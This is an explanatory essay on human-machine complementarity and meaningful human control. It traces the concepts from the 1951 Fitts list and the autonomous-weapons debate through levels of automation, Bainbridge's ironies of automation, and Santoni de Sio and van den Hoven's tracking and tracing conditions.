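# Human-machine complementarity and meaningful human control

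## What are human-machine complementarity and meaningful human control?

Human-machine complementarity means that a person and a machine have different abilities and each supplies what the other lacks. Meaningful human control is the demand that someone have enough influence over an automated system, and understand it well enough, to direct it by their own reasons and answer for what it does. Complementarity is an old idea from engineering, where designers have long had to decide which tasks to give to machines. The demand for meaningful human control dates from 2013 and began in a campaign against autonomous weapons. Both ideas apply whenever a hospital, an army or a court keeps a person beside a machine on the grounds that the person improves the results and keeps the machine in check. The first claim can be true of a system even when the second is false.

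### Complementarity and synergy

Baum and Laux (2026) use breast cancer screening as a simple example of complementarity in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement in AI. A program scans mammograms and flags likely abnormalities. A radiologist also reviews the images, considers the patient's history, and decides whether to recommend follow-up tests. The two complement each other because the program can scan large numbers of images without tiring, while the radiologist knows things about the patient that the images don't show.

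Synergy is a stricter notion that concerns results. A person and a machine achieve synergy when their joint result is more accurate than the result of either alone, or A(team) > max(A(person), A(machine)), where A is accuracy.

Some invented numbers show how the two come apart. Take a hundred scans that all contain a cancer. The program misses 10 of them and the radiologist, working alone, misses 15. Five scans defeat both. So the program catches 10 cancers that the radiologist would miss, the radiologist catches 5 that the program would miss, and if the pair settled every disagreement correctly they would miss only the 5 that neither can see. But the radiologist does not know which disagreements are which. Suppose she gives way in 6 of the 10 cases where the program is right, and stands her ground in 2 of the 5 where she is right. The pair then misses 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 cancers. That is better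 than the radiologist alone and worse than the program alone: complementary abilities, no synergy. (Recalling every patient whom either of them flags would also bring the misses down to 5, but at the price of more false alarms, which this example leaves out.)

Many researchers write "complementarity" when they mean synergy, so it helps to check which comparison a claim of complementarity rests on. Baum and Laux use the word differently, to contrast complementary with hybrid intelligence. In the complementary case, the person and the machine form separate judgments, which are then brought together. In the hybrid case, the person thinks through the machine, as in their example of a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries and risk zones only because an augmented-reality display draws them in. The distinction is a matter of degree and depends on whether the person could, in principle, have reached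 the same judgment by independent means.

Working with a machine may weaken a person's control over it. A clinician who has used a program for years to warn her of deteriorating patients may come to see danger the way the program does, even when she overrules it. She can still intervene, but she may now share the program's blind spots, which would make her less able to catch what it misses.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

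People talked about "human control" of weapons before they talked about "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds "human control" in a 2010 statement by experts who feared that such control would be lost, and in a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. The British non-governmental organisation Article 36 added the word "meaningful" in *Killer Robots* (2013).

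The occasion was a gap in British policy. Ministers had told parliament that weapon systems would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence described it as "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports its targets to one that fires on them by its own sensors, and held that such an attack could be entirely legal. Article 36 saw that a bare promise of human control rules out very little, since some person always sets some parameters of a mission, however autonomous the weapon. What mattered was how much control, and over what. The organisation asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and listed at least three requirements:

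- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason why a particular object came up as a target, the objectives of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- A human operator starts the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

Two years later, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) that without a clear definition the phrase could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that only appears to settle the matter. They compared what its advocates had written with how armed forces already use weapons, and identified three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use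 of weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control.

A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relies wholly on sensors and processors for information, and leaves computers to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful human control. A definition that excluded it would condemn weapons that nobody had been complaining about, so the standard cannot require people to see the target or steer the weapon all the way to it. They also describe a disagreement about the purpose of the standard. Some people think it only describes how to build and use weapons so that existing law can be applied effectively. Others think it is an additional rule that would make a weapon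 without meaningful human control illegal even if it complied with every existing law of war.

The third early text is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats by Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36. It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that people who press a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, without clearly understanding what is going on, do not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise matters more, because it means that a person can be present, and even act, without exercising meaningful control.

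Roff and Moyes then broadened the concept. They list four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Several of these are in place or missing long before an attack begins, since a commander cannot make an unpredictable weapon predictable on the day. They therefore apply control to design and training, the attack itself, and the inquiry afterwards.

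The phrase is now used well beyond weapons. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, apply it to automated cars, among other things. They recall the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 even though it carried a safety driver. The investigation centred on the operator's complacency and on whether the vehicle was controllable. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, extend the idea to medical diagnosis and to programs that assist judges. They require that a physician who disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion be able to change it, and that the changed result take effect. For high-risk uses such as surgical robots, they would leave every final decision to a person.

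Article 36's paper came out in 2013, five years before that of the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whom some of this later writing credits with the concept. They added a theory built on the conditions of tracking (the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people) and tracing (its behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands it technically and morally).

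### "Meaningful" and its rivals

"Meaningful" is an odd word for a standard, but it was chosen deliberately. Roff and Moyes treat it mainly as a marker that the concept still needs a collective definition, and otherwise use "human control" and "meaningful human control" interchangeably. Opinions differ on whether this openness is a strength. A critic writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts "human" and "control" but calls "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of the debate on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR was less concerned about the word, noting that the laws of war already contain terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that no treaty defines. Its researchers worried more that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from Article 36's phrase, since control over a weapon system, over its critical functions and over each attack are different things. In 2025, Reaching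 Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil-society record of the talks in Geneva, reported that Article 36 itself described such phrases as an "overarching shorthand" that gets its substance from more specific obligations. That seems right. A slogan can be open, but a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologist is in control needs the specific requirements.

Some English texts use "significant human control" instead, most likely because of translation. A 2024 report by the Secretary-General of the United Nations contains the same paragraph in several languages. The English version has "meaningful human control", and the Spanish has "control humano significativo". The French version, *Systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (2024), has "contrôle humain véritable", which is closer to "genuine". But French usage varies, and Human Rights Watch's *Plaidoyer contre les robots tueurs*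 translates the English phrase as "contrôle humain significatif". Translating "significatif" or "significativo" word for word into English gives "significant". This explanation of the English variant is a guess, though a natural one. Nothing in these texts suggests a separate or lower standard, so "significant human control" is best read as the same term.

The US directive of 2012 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a rival to "meaningful human control" that changes both the adjective and the noun. UNIDIR considered "judgment" a more passive idea than "control". The United States has continued to object to a focus on "control", as the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) records, even as support for the term has grown among other states.

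The difference between "effective" and "meaningful" control is less clear. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) lists "contrôle significatif", "contrôle effectif" and "jugement humain approprié" as possible levels of human control, whereas Roff and Moyes use "effective human control" in passing with no apparent change in meaning. Flemisch and colleagues do distinguish the two words. In their example, a drug dealer may control his attack dog effectively, in that the dog does what he wants, but they reserve "meaningful" for control that also responds to social and ethical concerns, such as a police officer's control of a well-trained police dog. Outside their work, the choice between the two words is weak evidence of a difference in meaning.

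### Gates and switches

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop", a metaphor that suggests the person in the loop is a little closer to the machine. Baum and Laux replace it with a causal question, asking what happens if the person does nothing.

A human in the loop must act before the system can produce a decision, a role Baum and Laux call a gate. A human on the loop, which they call a switch, can stop or change what the system does, but the system can run without them. Their clearest illustration uses an older scale that ranks automation by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The two levels are adjacent on the scale, but the human has to act to let the suggestion through at level 5 and to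 stop it at level 6. If a radiologist must sign every recall letter and she falls ill, no letters go out. If the letters go out at five o'clock unless she cancels them, they all still go out when she is ill, including the mistaken ones.

A routine signature is therefore still a gate, even if the signer gives it little thought, as long as the letter can't be sent without it. A person at a switch who watches closely and lets everything pass has no causal effect on those outputs, but she isn't idle, because she would have stopped a bad one.

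The same person can hold different positions for different decisions. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver to confirm each lane change (a gate), picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it (a switch), and brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to step in. The driver may still influence the braking by adjusting the system's sensitivity beforehand and revising the setting later based on how the car behaved. This is anticipatory oversight, control exercised before a system acts by setting and later revising the rules it must follow.

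None of these positions amounts to meaningful control. The person at the "fire" button in Roff and Moyes's second premise is a perfect gate. Article 36's three requirements are a gate (the positive action) plus the information and accountability that would make the gate worthwhile. Baum and Laux likewise use "human oversight", or supervision, only when a person is prepared and positioned to monitor a system and step in to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that a well-prepared person at a switch can protect people better than a gatekeeper who approves everything.

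A diagram of the system is therefore not enough to judge human control. If the radiologist's signature is a gate, we also need to know what her judgment contributes, because a gate that improves no decisions only adds delay. A switch works only if somebody notices when to use it, and people struggle to stay attentive when a machine is nearly always right and leaves them little to do. Besides attention, supervision requires information, time, skill and the authority to overrule the machine. The demand for meaningful human control began with a worry that a machine might kill the wrong people and nobody would answer for it, so we also need to ask whether the person whose name is on a decision had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

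## How should work be divided between people and machines?

Much of the thinking about this question goes back to a report on air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board was planning a future control system, and it paid ten psychologists to work out what research on human operators the plan would need. They first had to guess which tasks those operators would still do. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) therefore includes a list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Engineers still use this list, known as the Fitts list or MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at").

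### The Fitts list

In 1951, people were better than machines at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store built up over years, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and with great force, repeating routine tasks, computing and other deductive reasoning, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, and doing many things at once.

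Some of these entries rested on measurements. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented in the air took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls after being shown their instrument panel and told to level the aircraft. An autopilot would have responded much sooner. Fitts and colleagues admitted that they had little more than informed opinion for other entries.

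Read literally, the list implies that a designer should give each task to whichever party does it better. But the report that introduced the list also warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and it said designers had to weigh other things, including cost, training and the upkeep of skills. It noted that a pilot who relies too heavily on the autopilot may lose some of the ability to fly by hand.

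Fitts and colleagues also distrusted an arrangement that has since become very common, in which a machine does the work and a person watches for trouble. Someone who may have to take over in an emergency needs to know what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before. But long periods of inactivity make people bored and inattentive, so they called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert. They suggested that machines should monitor people instead, for example by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of air. The chairman of the committee that published the report expected readers to dispute this, and the authors listed it as a hypothesis to test.

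The 1951 list of what people do better than machines has held up less well than the warning about monitoring. Computers can now recognise patterns and draw general conclusions from large amounts of data, which only people could do then. A division of labour based on the list has to be redone whenever machines improve.

### Complementary or comparable?

In a 1963 paper, Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in the existing versions of the list were all correct, but he objected to comparing people with machines at all. To compare them at a task, we have to describe the task in terms that fit both, and in practice those are engineering terms such as speed, accuracy and capacity. But once we can describe a task exactly in those terms, we can in principle build a machine to do it, and the machine will usually do it better. A designer who keeps making such comparisons will therefore keep finding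 reasons to remove the person. Fitts had conceded much the same in 1962, when he wrote that our inability to build a machine that matches a person at some function only shows how little we understand about the person.

Jordan's alternative was to treat people and machines as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. On this view, the designer should ask how the two can do a job together instead of which does better at each part of it.

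This objection seems right if the list is meant as a permanent guide, but it is less convincing as advice to someone who has to design a control room by the end of the year. Saying that people and machines "are complementary" does not settle whether the computer or the controller should work out the landing sequence. Comparing them at least gives an answer, though it will eventually be out of date.

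J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, had already described in more detail how such a partnership might work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) modelled it on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. When he recorded his working hours in 1957, he found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. At one point he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent hours converting their figures before he could compare them, which then took only a few seconds.

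Licklider proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the searching, converting, calculating and plotting. People would also handle situations that are each very unlikely but together too common to ignore. He did not expect a sharp boundary. If a person and a computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests what the person was already inclined to do, it is hard to say whose decision it was. That is a benefit if we care only about the quality of the decision, but it is awkward if somebody later has to answer for it.

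Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever. He granted that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of the work we now think only it can do. He defended symbiosis as the best arrangement for the interim, which he put at 15 years, though he allowed that it could be 10 or 500. He also qualified his claim that people will set the goals, adding "at least in the early years".

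Licklider contrasted symbiosis with what many engineers were building. He observed that operators of some large computer systems were there mainly to perform functions that nobody had managed to automate. The designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short. In this leftover approach, designers automate whatever they can and give people the rest. Unlike designers who use the Fitts list, they don't consider what people are good at, so a person's job may be an odd assortment of unrelated tasks.

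### Levels of automation and stages of a task

Both the list and the leftover approach treat each task as belonging either to the person or to the machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles at MIT, described the ground in between. Their scale has ten levels, which later authors usually give in roughly this form:

1. The person does everything.
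2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should.
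10. The computer decides and acts on its own, and disregards the person.

Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch separates level 5 from level 6. From level 7 onward, the person learns of an action only after it has happened, if at all.

Most of the scale concerns choosing and acting, so a single number poorly describes a system that leaves every choice to the person but controls what the person sees. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by splitting a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and setting the level of automation separately for each.

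The table shows what each stage might look like, with little automation and with a lot, when an air traffic controller has to keep two aircraft apart.

| Stage | Little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The controller watches a radar screen and asks pilots for their altitude | The system collects every aircraft's position, altitude and speed, and highlights some of them |
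| Analysing it | The controller judges by eye whether two tracks will cross | The system projects the tracks forward and warns of a conflict in six minutes |
| Deciding | The controller thinks of a way to separate the aircraft | The system picks one: the northbound aircraft descends 2,000 feet |
| Acting | The controller gives the instruction by radio | The system sends the instruction to the cockpit |

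A designer might automate the first two stages heavily, then have the system propose three manoeuvres and let the controller choose one and send the instruction with a single keystroke. Another designer might use the same equipment but have the system choose the manoeuvre and send the instruction after ten seconds unless the controller objects. The two systems could share nearly all their software, but only the second would send an instruction when the controller wasn't paying attention.

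Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed a way to choose the levels of automation. The designer first asks how a given level would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Where errors would have serious consequences, the researchers were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than the decision.

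That is sensible advice, but it doesn't make the early stages safe. In the first design, the controller has full authority to choose among three manoeuvres, but if the system fails to project a conflict, she never gets to choose, because nothing on the screen indicates that a choice is needed.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied how the leftover approach affects the operators who remain. Her examples came mostly from chemical plants and power stations, with some from aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described two problems that arise when designers regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. The designers' own mistakes can become a major source of trouble in the plant, and operators must still do the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

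The tasks left to people are usually to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting the target in both directions. After years of watching a machine, an experienced operator may have lost this skill. Yet people usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

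The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over in seconds has no time to do this. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators, and that the next generation of supervisors would never have those skills. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) states that an unskilled supervisor wouldn't know what to look for when monitoring.

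Bainbridge inferred from experiments on vigilance that nobody can watch for rare faults for long, so an alarm has to do it. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them log the readings, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an operator who never gets bored. Managers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it makes them properly. If the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its working in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor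 has been given an impossible task."

This argument works best when the operator has the same information as the computer and is less able to use it. The radiologist in Baum and Laux's example knows things about her patient that the scans don't show, so she can have good grounds for disagreeing with a program that reads scans better than she does. How often such disagreement improves the result has to be measured, but her task of checking the program isn't impossible in Bainbridge's sense. A supervisor with no independent information is much worse placed to check it.

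Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if managers consider that absurd, practise on a simulator. If a person must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Some failures unfold within seconds, too fast for a person to respond, so they need a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought that the plant should not exist. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper is under five pages long and contains no new experiment, but it remains relevant. A recent blog series, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies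 it to office workers who supervise AI agents.

### Does automation replace a piece of human work?

Bainbridge thought that assigning people and machines the tasks each does best was "no longer sufficient", since it ignored how the two work together and how operators keep their skills and motivation. Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected the method in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. They argued that it relies on substitution, the idea that a designer can replace a piece of human work with a machine and leave everything else unchanged. In their view, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer who only asks "who does what" will miss its main effects. They proposed asking instead how to make people and automation "get along together".

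The 1951 report contains a good example, although it concerns new equipment rather than automation. Control centres had introduced new boards for tracking flights, and in most centres the boards were placed so that the controller's assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. The assistant could therefore help with less of the work and, more importantly, stopped learning the controller's job by watching it. Fitts and colleagues thought the aviation authority might soon have to set up special schools as a result. Nobody had noticed that the old boards allowed assistants to learn this way, because nobody had listed training the next controller as a function.

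Lists can also omit parts of a task because of how they describe it. Schraagen uses driving as an example in *Bounded Autonomy*. A driver who sees a cyclist approaching fast and avoiding eye contact will wait, even with the right of way, but may go ahead if the cyclist looks up and slows down. Part of the task is a negotiation between two people. An engineer who describes driving only as perceiving objects and reacting to them will not think to automate that negotiation or assign it to anyone.

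Dekker and Woods's position doesn't remove the need to decide what to automate. A method prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983 describes the allocation of control functions as "an intractable problem" that gets worse as systems grow more complex, but it still offers a procedure because power stations need one. In 1997, specialists debated whether anyone could ever allocate functions on a rational basis. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) records that Woods spoke for the side that said it could, though a formal debate is weak evidence of what a speaker believes. It seems best to keep the allocation but treat it as a first guess, and watch how people's work changes once the machine is in use.

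### Who should choose the target?

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, brought this debate to bear on the control of weapons in the 2010s. His division of labour looks like an updated Fitts list, with computers better at calculation, searching large amounts of data and responding quickly, and people better at deliberation, judgment and dealing with novel situations. But he added a distinction from psychology between two kinds of human reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and effortless, and it serves us well in routine tasks. Deliberate reasoning is slow, takes attention and is easily disrupted by stress. When people reason automatically they tend to suppress doubt, accept what they are told and overlook evidence that is missing. Sharkey concluded that a decision to attack needs deliberate reasoning, and he ranked forms of control by how much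 room they leave for it:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

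Sharkey considers the first level ideal, provided that the commander knows the situation in the target area, has time to think about the target and the likely incidental harm, and can quickly call off the attack. The second may be acceptable if the person has enough time to deliberate over each choice. He rejects the other three.

Sharkey's rejection of the third level is the most interesting, because at that level a person still has to approve the target. He worried about automation bias, in this case that the person would accept the program's target even when it was wrong. Someone who sees one proposed target and an "approve" button has little reason to look for another. Roff and Moyes had the same worry about the person at the "fire" button. But control also depends heavily on Sharkey's conditions about time and knowledge. An officer at level 2 who has to work through fifty targets in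 ten minutes will deliberate less than one at level 3 who has an hour for a single target.

Sharkey's scale also begins late in the process. Schraagen points out that military targeting can involve hundreds of people over months, so much of the deliberation may happen long before anyone approves a strike. That deliberation may be out of date by the time of the strike, which is a reason to keep Sharkey's requirement that the commander know the current situation.

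Sometimes nobody can supervise a system while it is running. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, give the examples of jammed communications, defences that must respond too fast for people, and more systems than the available staff can watch. They conclude that people may then have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, when and how a system operates. Naval guns such as the Phalanx already work this way. Once the crew activates it, the gun finds and fires at incoming objects whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that operators have set. This is level 4 at best on Sharkey's scale. It is easier to accept than the same arrangement for attacks on people, because there is little to deliberate about when a missile is seconds from the ship. But such guns will also destroy a friendly target that matches the settings.

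### Reasoning, memory and attention

In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that starts from what any group must do to make a decision, rather than from a comparison of whole tasks. They identify three basic processes (reasoning, memory and attention) and treat each as something that people and AI systems can share. They use "complementarity" to mean synergy, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes as the usual sense in research on human-AI interaction.

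In breast screening, a program and a radiologist might share the work of attention, memory and reasoning. For attention, the program marks a region of the scan, and the radiologist also checks the unmarked areas. For memory, the program retrieves the patient's earlier scans, while the radiologist remembers what the patient told her last year. For reasoning, the program estimates the probability of cancer, and the radiologist weighs that estimate against the patient's history and the risks of a biopsy. Anita Williams Woolley, one of the authors, describes the aim in Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* as a team in which AI helps people notice, remember and work out more than they otherwise would, and people contribute context, judgment and accountability.

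The framework answers Jordan fairly well because it measures success by the joint result and doesn't need to decide whether the person or the machine is better at each function. It also rules out the leftover approach, since its design principles start with defining goals and constraints and then dividing up roles, so the designer chooses the person's job. The principle of continuous training and evaluation directly addresses Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, although it is the part an organisation will be most tempted to cut once the system works well.

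Gonzalez and colleagues partly answer Dekker and Woods by including shared mental models (a common understanding of the task and of each other's part in it) and well-calibrated trust among the conditions for success. Both affect how people and machines work together. But dividing up roles is still allocation, and the roles will shift as people adapt to the system. Continuous evaluation could detect these shifts if evaluators examine how the work has changed as well as how accurate the results are.

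Bainbridge's impossible task is harder to deal with. If the AI reasons better than the person and has access to everything the person knows, dividing the reasoning between them gives the person no better grounds for overruling it. The 1951 list assigned judgment to people, and Woolley still does, but adds accountability. A designer can make the radiologist accountable in her job description, but that will not give her the time or independent information she needs to catch the program's mistakes.

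## What makes human control meaningful?

The campaigners and officials who first wrote about meaningful human control listed requirements, such as adequate information and a positive human action, but gave no theory of why these amount to control. Philosophers already had such theories from long debate about when people control their actions well enough to deserve blame for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapted one of these theories to machines, introducing tracking and tracing.

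### Control over one's own actions

One account of meaningful human control starts from "guidance control", an idea the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. The idea belongs to compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes in their brains, upbringing and circumstances. If responsibility depended on a special human power to escape such causes, handing a decision to a machine would end anyone's responsibility for it. For a compatibilist, responsibility depends only on whether the right kind of process led to the action, and a machine can be part of such a process.

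For Fischer and Ravizza, the process must meet two conditions. First, it must respond to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that she ought to go out, but her phobia keeps her indoors. She is excused because she can't act on the reason she recognises. Second, the process must be the person's own. A brainwashed man may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin as her way of deciding, so she can't blame the coin for the outcome.

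The coin is a very simple machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven went further and treated an autonomous weapon or car as part of the process through which people decide and act. They based their tracking condition on the first condition and their tracing condition on the second.

### Tracking

To explain what it means for a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, you are watching a Wimbledon final and leave the room when Federer is about to beat Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer also beats Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds, but you didn't know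 that he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

Nozick therefore required a belief to vary with the facts. If P is the proposition in question, then:

1. If P were false, the person would not believe P.
2. If P were true, the person would believe P.

Now let P be "there are children at the target", and let a weapon's sensors replace the television. The sensors must report children if there are any and none if there are none, across a range of situations that could have arisen. They don't have to be perfectly reliable, so a probabilistic system can meet this condition, but someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

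The condition requires both accurate sensors and behaviour that changes as people's reasons change. If the presence of children gives the commander a reason to call off the attack, the system must stop it.

A system's good record doesn't show that it meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to correctly distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs by checking for snow in the background, because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf, but nobody who looked only at its correct answers would have noticed the problem.

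Engineers usually think of control as a causal link between a controller and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking shifts the emphasis to how well the machine's behaviour fits the controller's reasons and changes with them. Which reasons are relevant depends on the system and where it is used. A care robot should probably respond to signs of distress more readily than a robot in a shop, and a car doesn't need to respond to the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition could still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about which norms apply.

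### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been incapable of driving properly at that moment. We still blame him, because he chose to drink when he knew that he would be driving. His responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from one person at two times to the many people who design, buy and use a machine. At least one of them must:

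- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility, but they have had little training and overestimate the weapon. The necessary understanding is split between the two groups, which may create a responsibility gap.

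Tracing is also meant to prevent harm, since a person who knows what a system can do wrong and expects to answer for it has a motive to act early. A pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system should find out before the flight whether it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He can't inspect everything himself, so he has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If he made reasonable checks and the system still prevented him from acting as he should, responsibility may trace back to those people. The designers must make such checks possible.

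Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that the account is deliberately vague about whether this person must understand a system's inner logic or only know how it typically behaves. Testers can learn a lot about how a neural network behaves without being able to explain how it reaches a particular output, so the stricter reading would put many current systems outside meaningful control.

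### At the controls but not in control

Neither condition requires a person to operate the system while it acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. Planners could give such cars their own lanes, and the traffic system as a whole would then respond to the reason not to run people over, without anyone in the car doing anything. Tracing can likewise lead to a person who made the important decision months earlier.

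Writers on autonomous weapons had disagreed about the same question. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and critic of these weapons, argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thought that commanders could keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures when choosing where to send a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that following the procedures is enough at present, because a general may not be able to make all the judgments that the job officially requires. These include how the weapon will behave in a particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could shut it down in time.

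A person can be at the controls and still satisfy neither condition. Horowitz and Scharre imagined an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. Suppose the light goes on because the sensors have mistaken a school bus for a military truck. The operator can't see the bus, so she presses the button, and the attack goes ahead despite an overwhelming reason against it. She also doesn't know what mistakes the sensors tend to make, so the attack doesn't trace back to any understanding on her part. If nobody else in the chain meets the two conditions, the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though a person triggers every shot.

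Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. She is a war criminal, but they count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it serves her reasons and she understands what she is doing.

### "Brake now" and "get home safely"

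In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) used "dual-mode" cars, which can either drive themselves or be driven by a person, to work out what tracking involves in practice. They started with John Michon's 1985 model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into strategic planning (choosing a route), tactical manoeuvring (overtaking, for example) and operational control (steering and braking). On this model, we might say that a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to her at any of the three levels. When the car drives itself, the software takes over the tactical and operational levels and the person keeps the strategic one.

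Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this model sets too low a standard for control. A passenger who has typed in an address would count as in control, even if she has no idea how the car will get her there. The model also treats people and software as the same kind of controller, although only people can be responsible for a crash.

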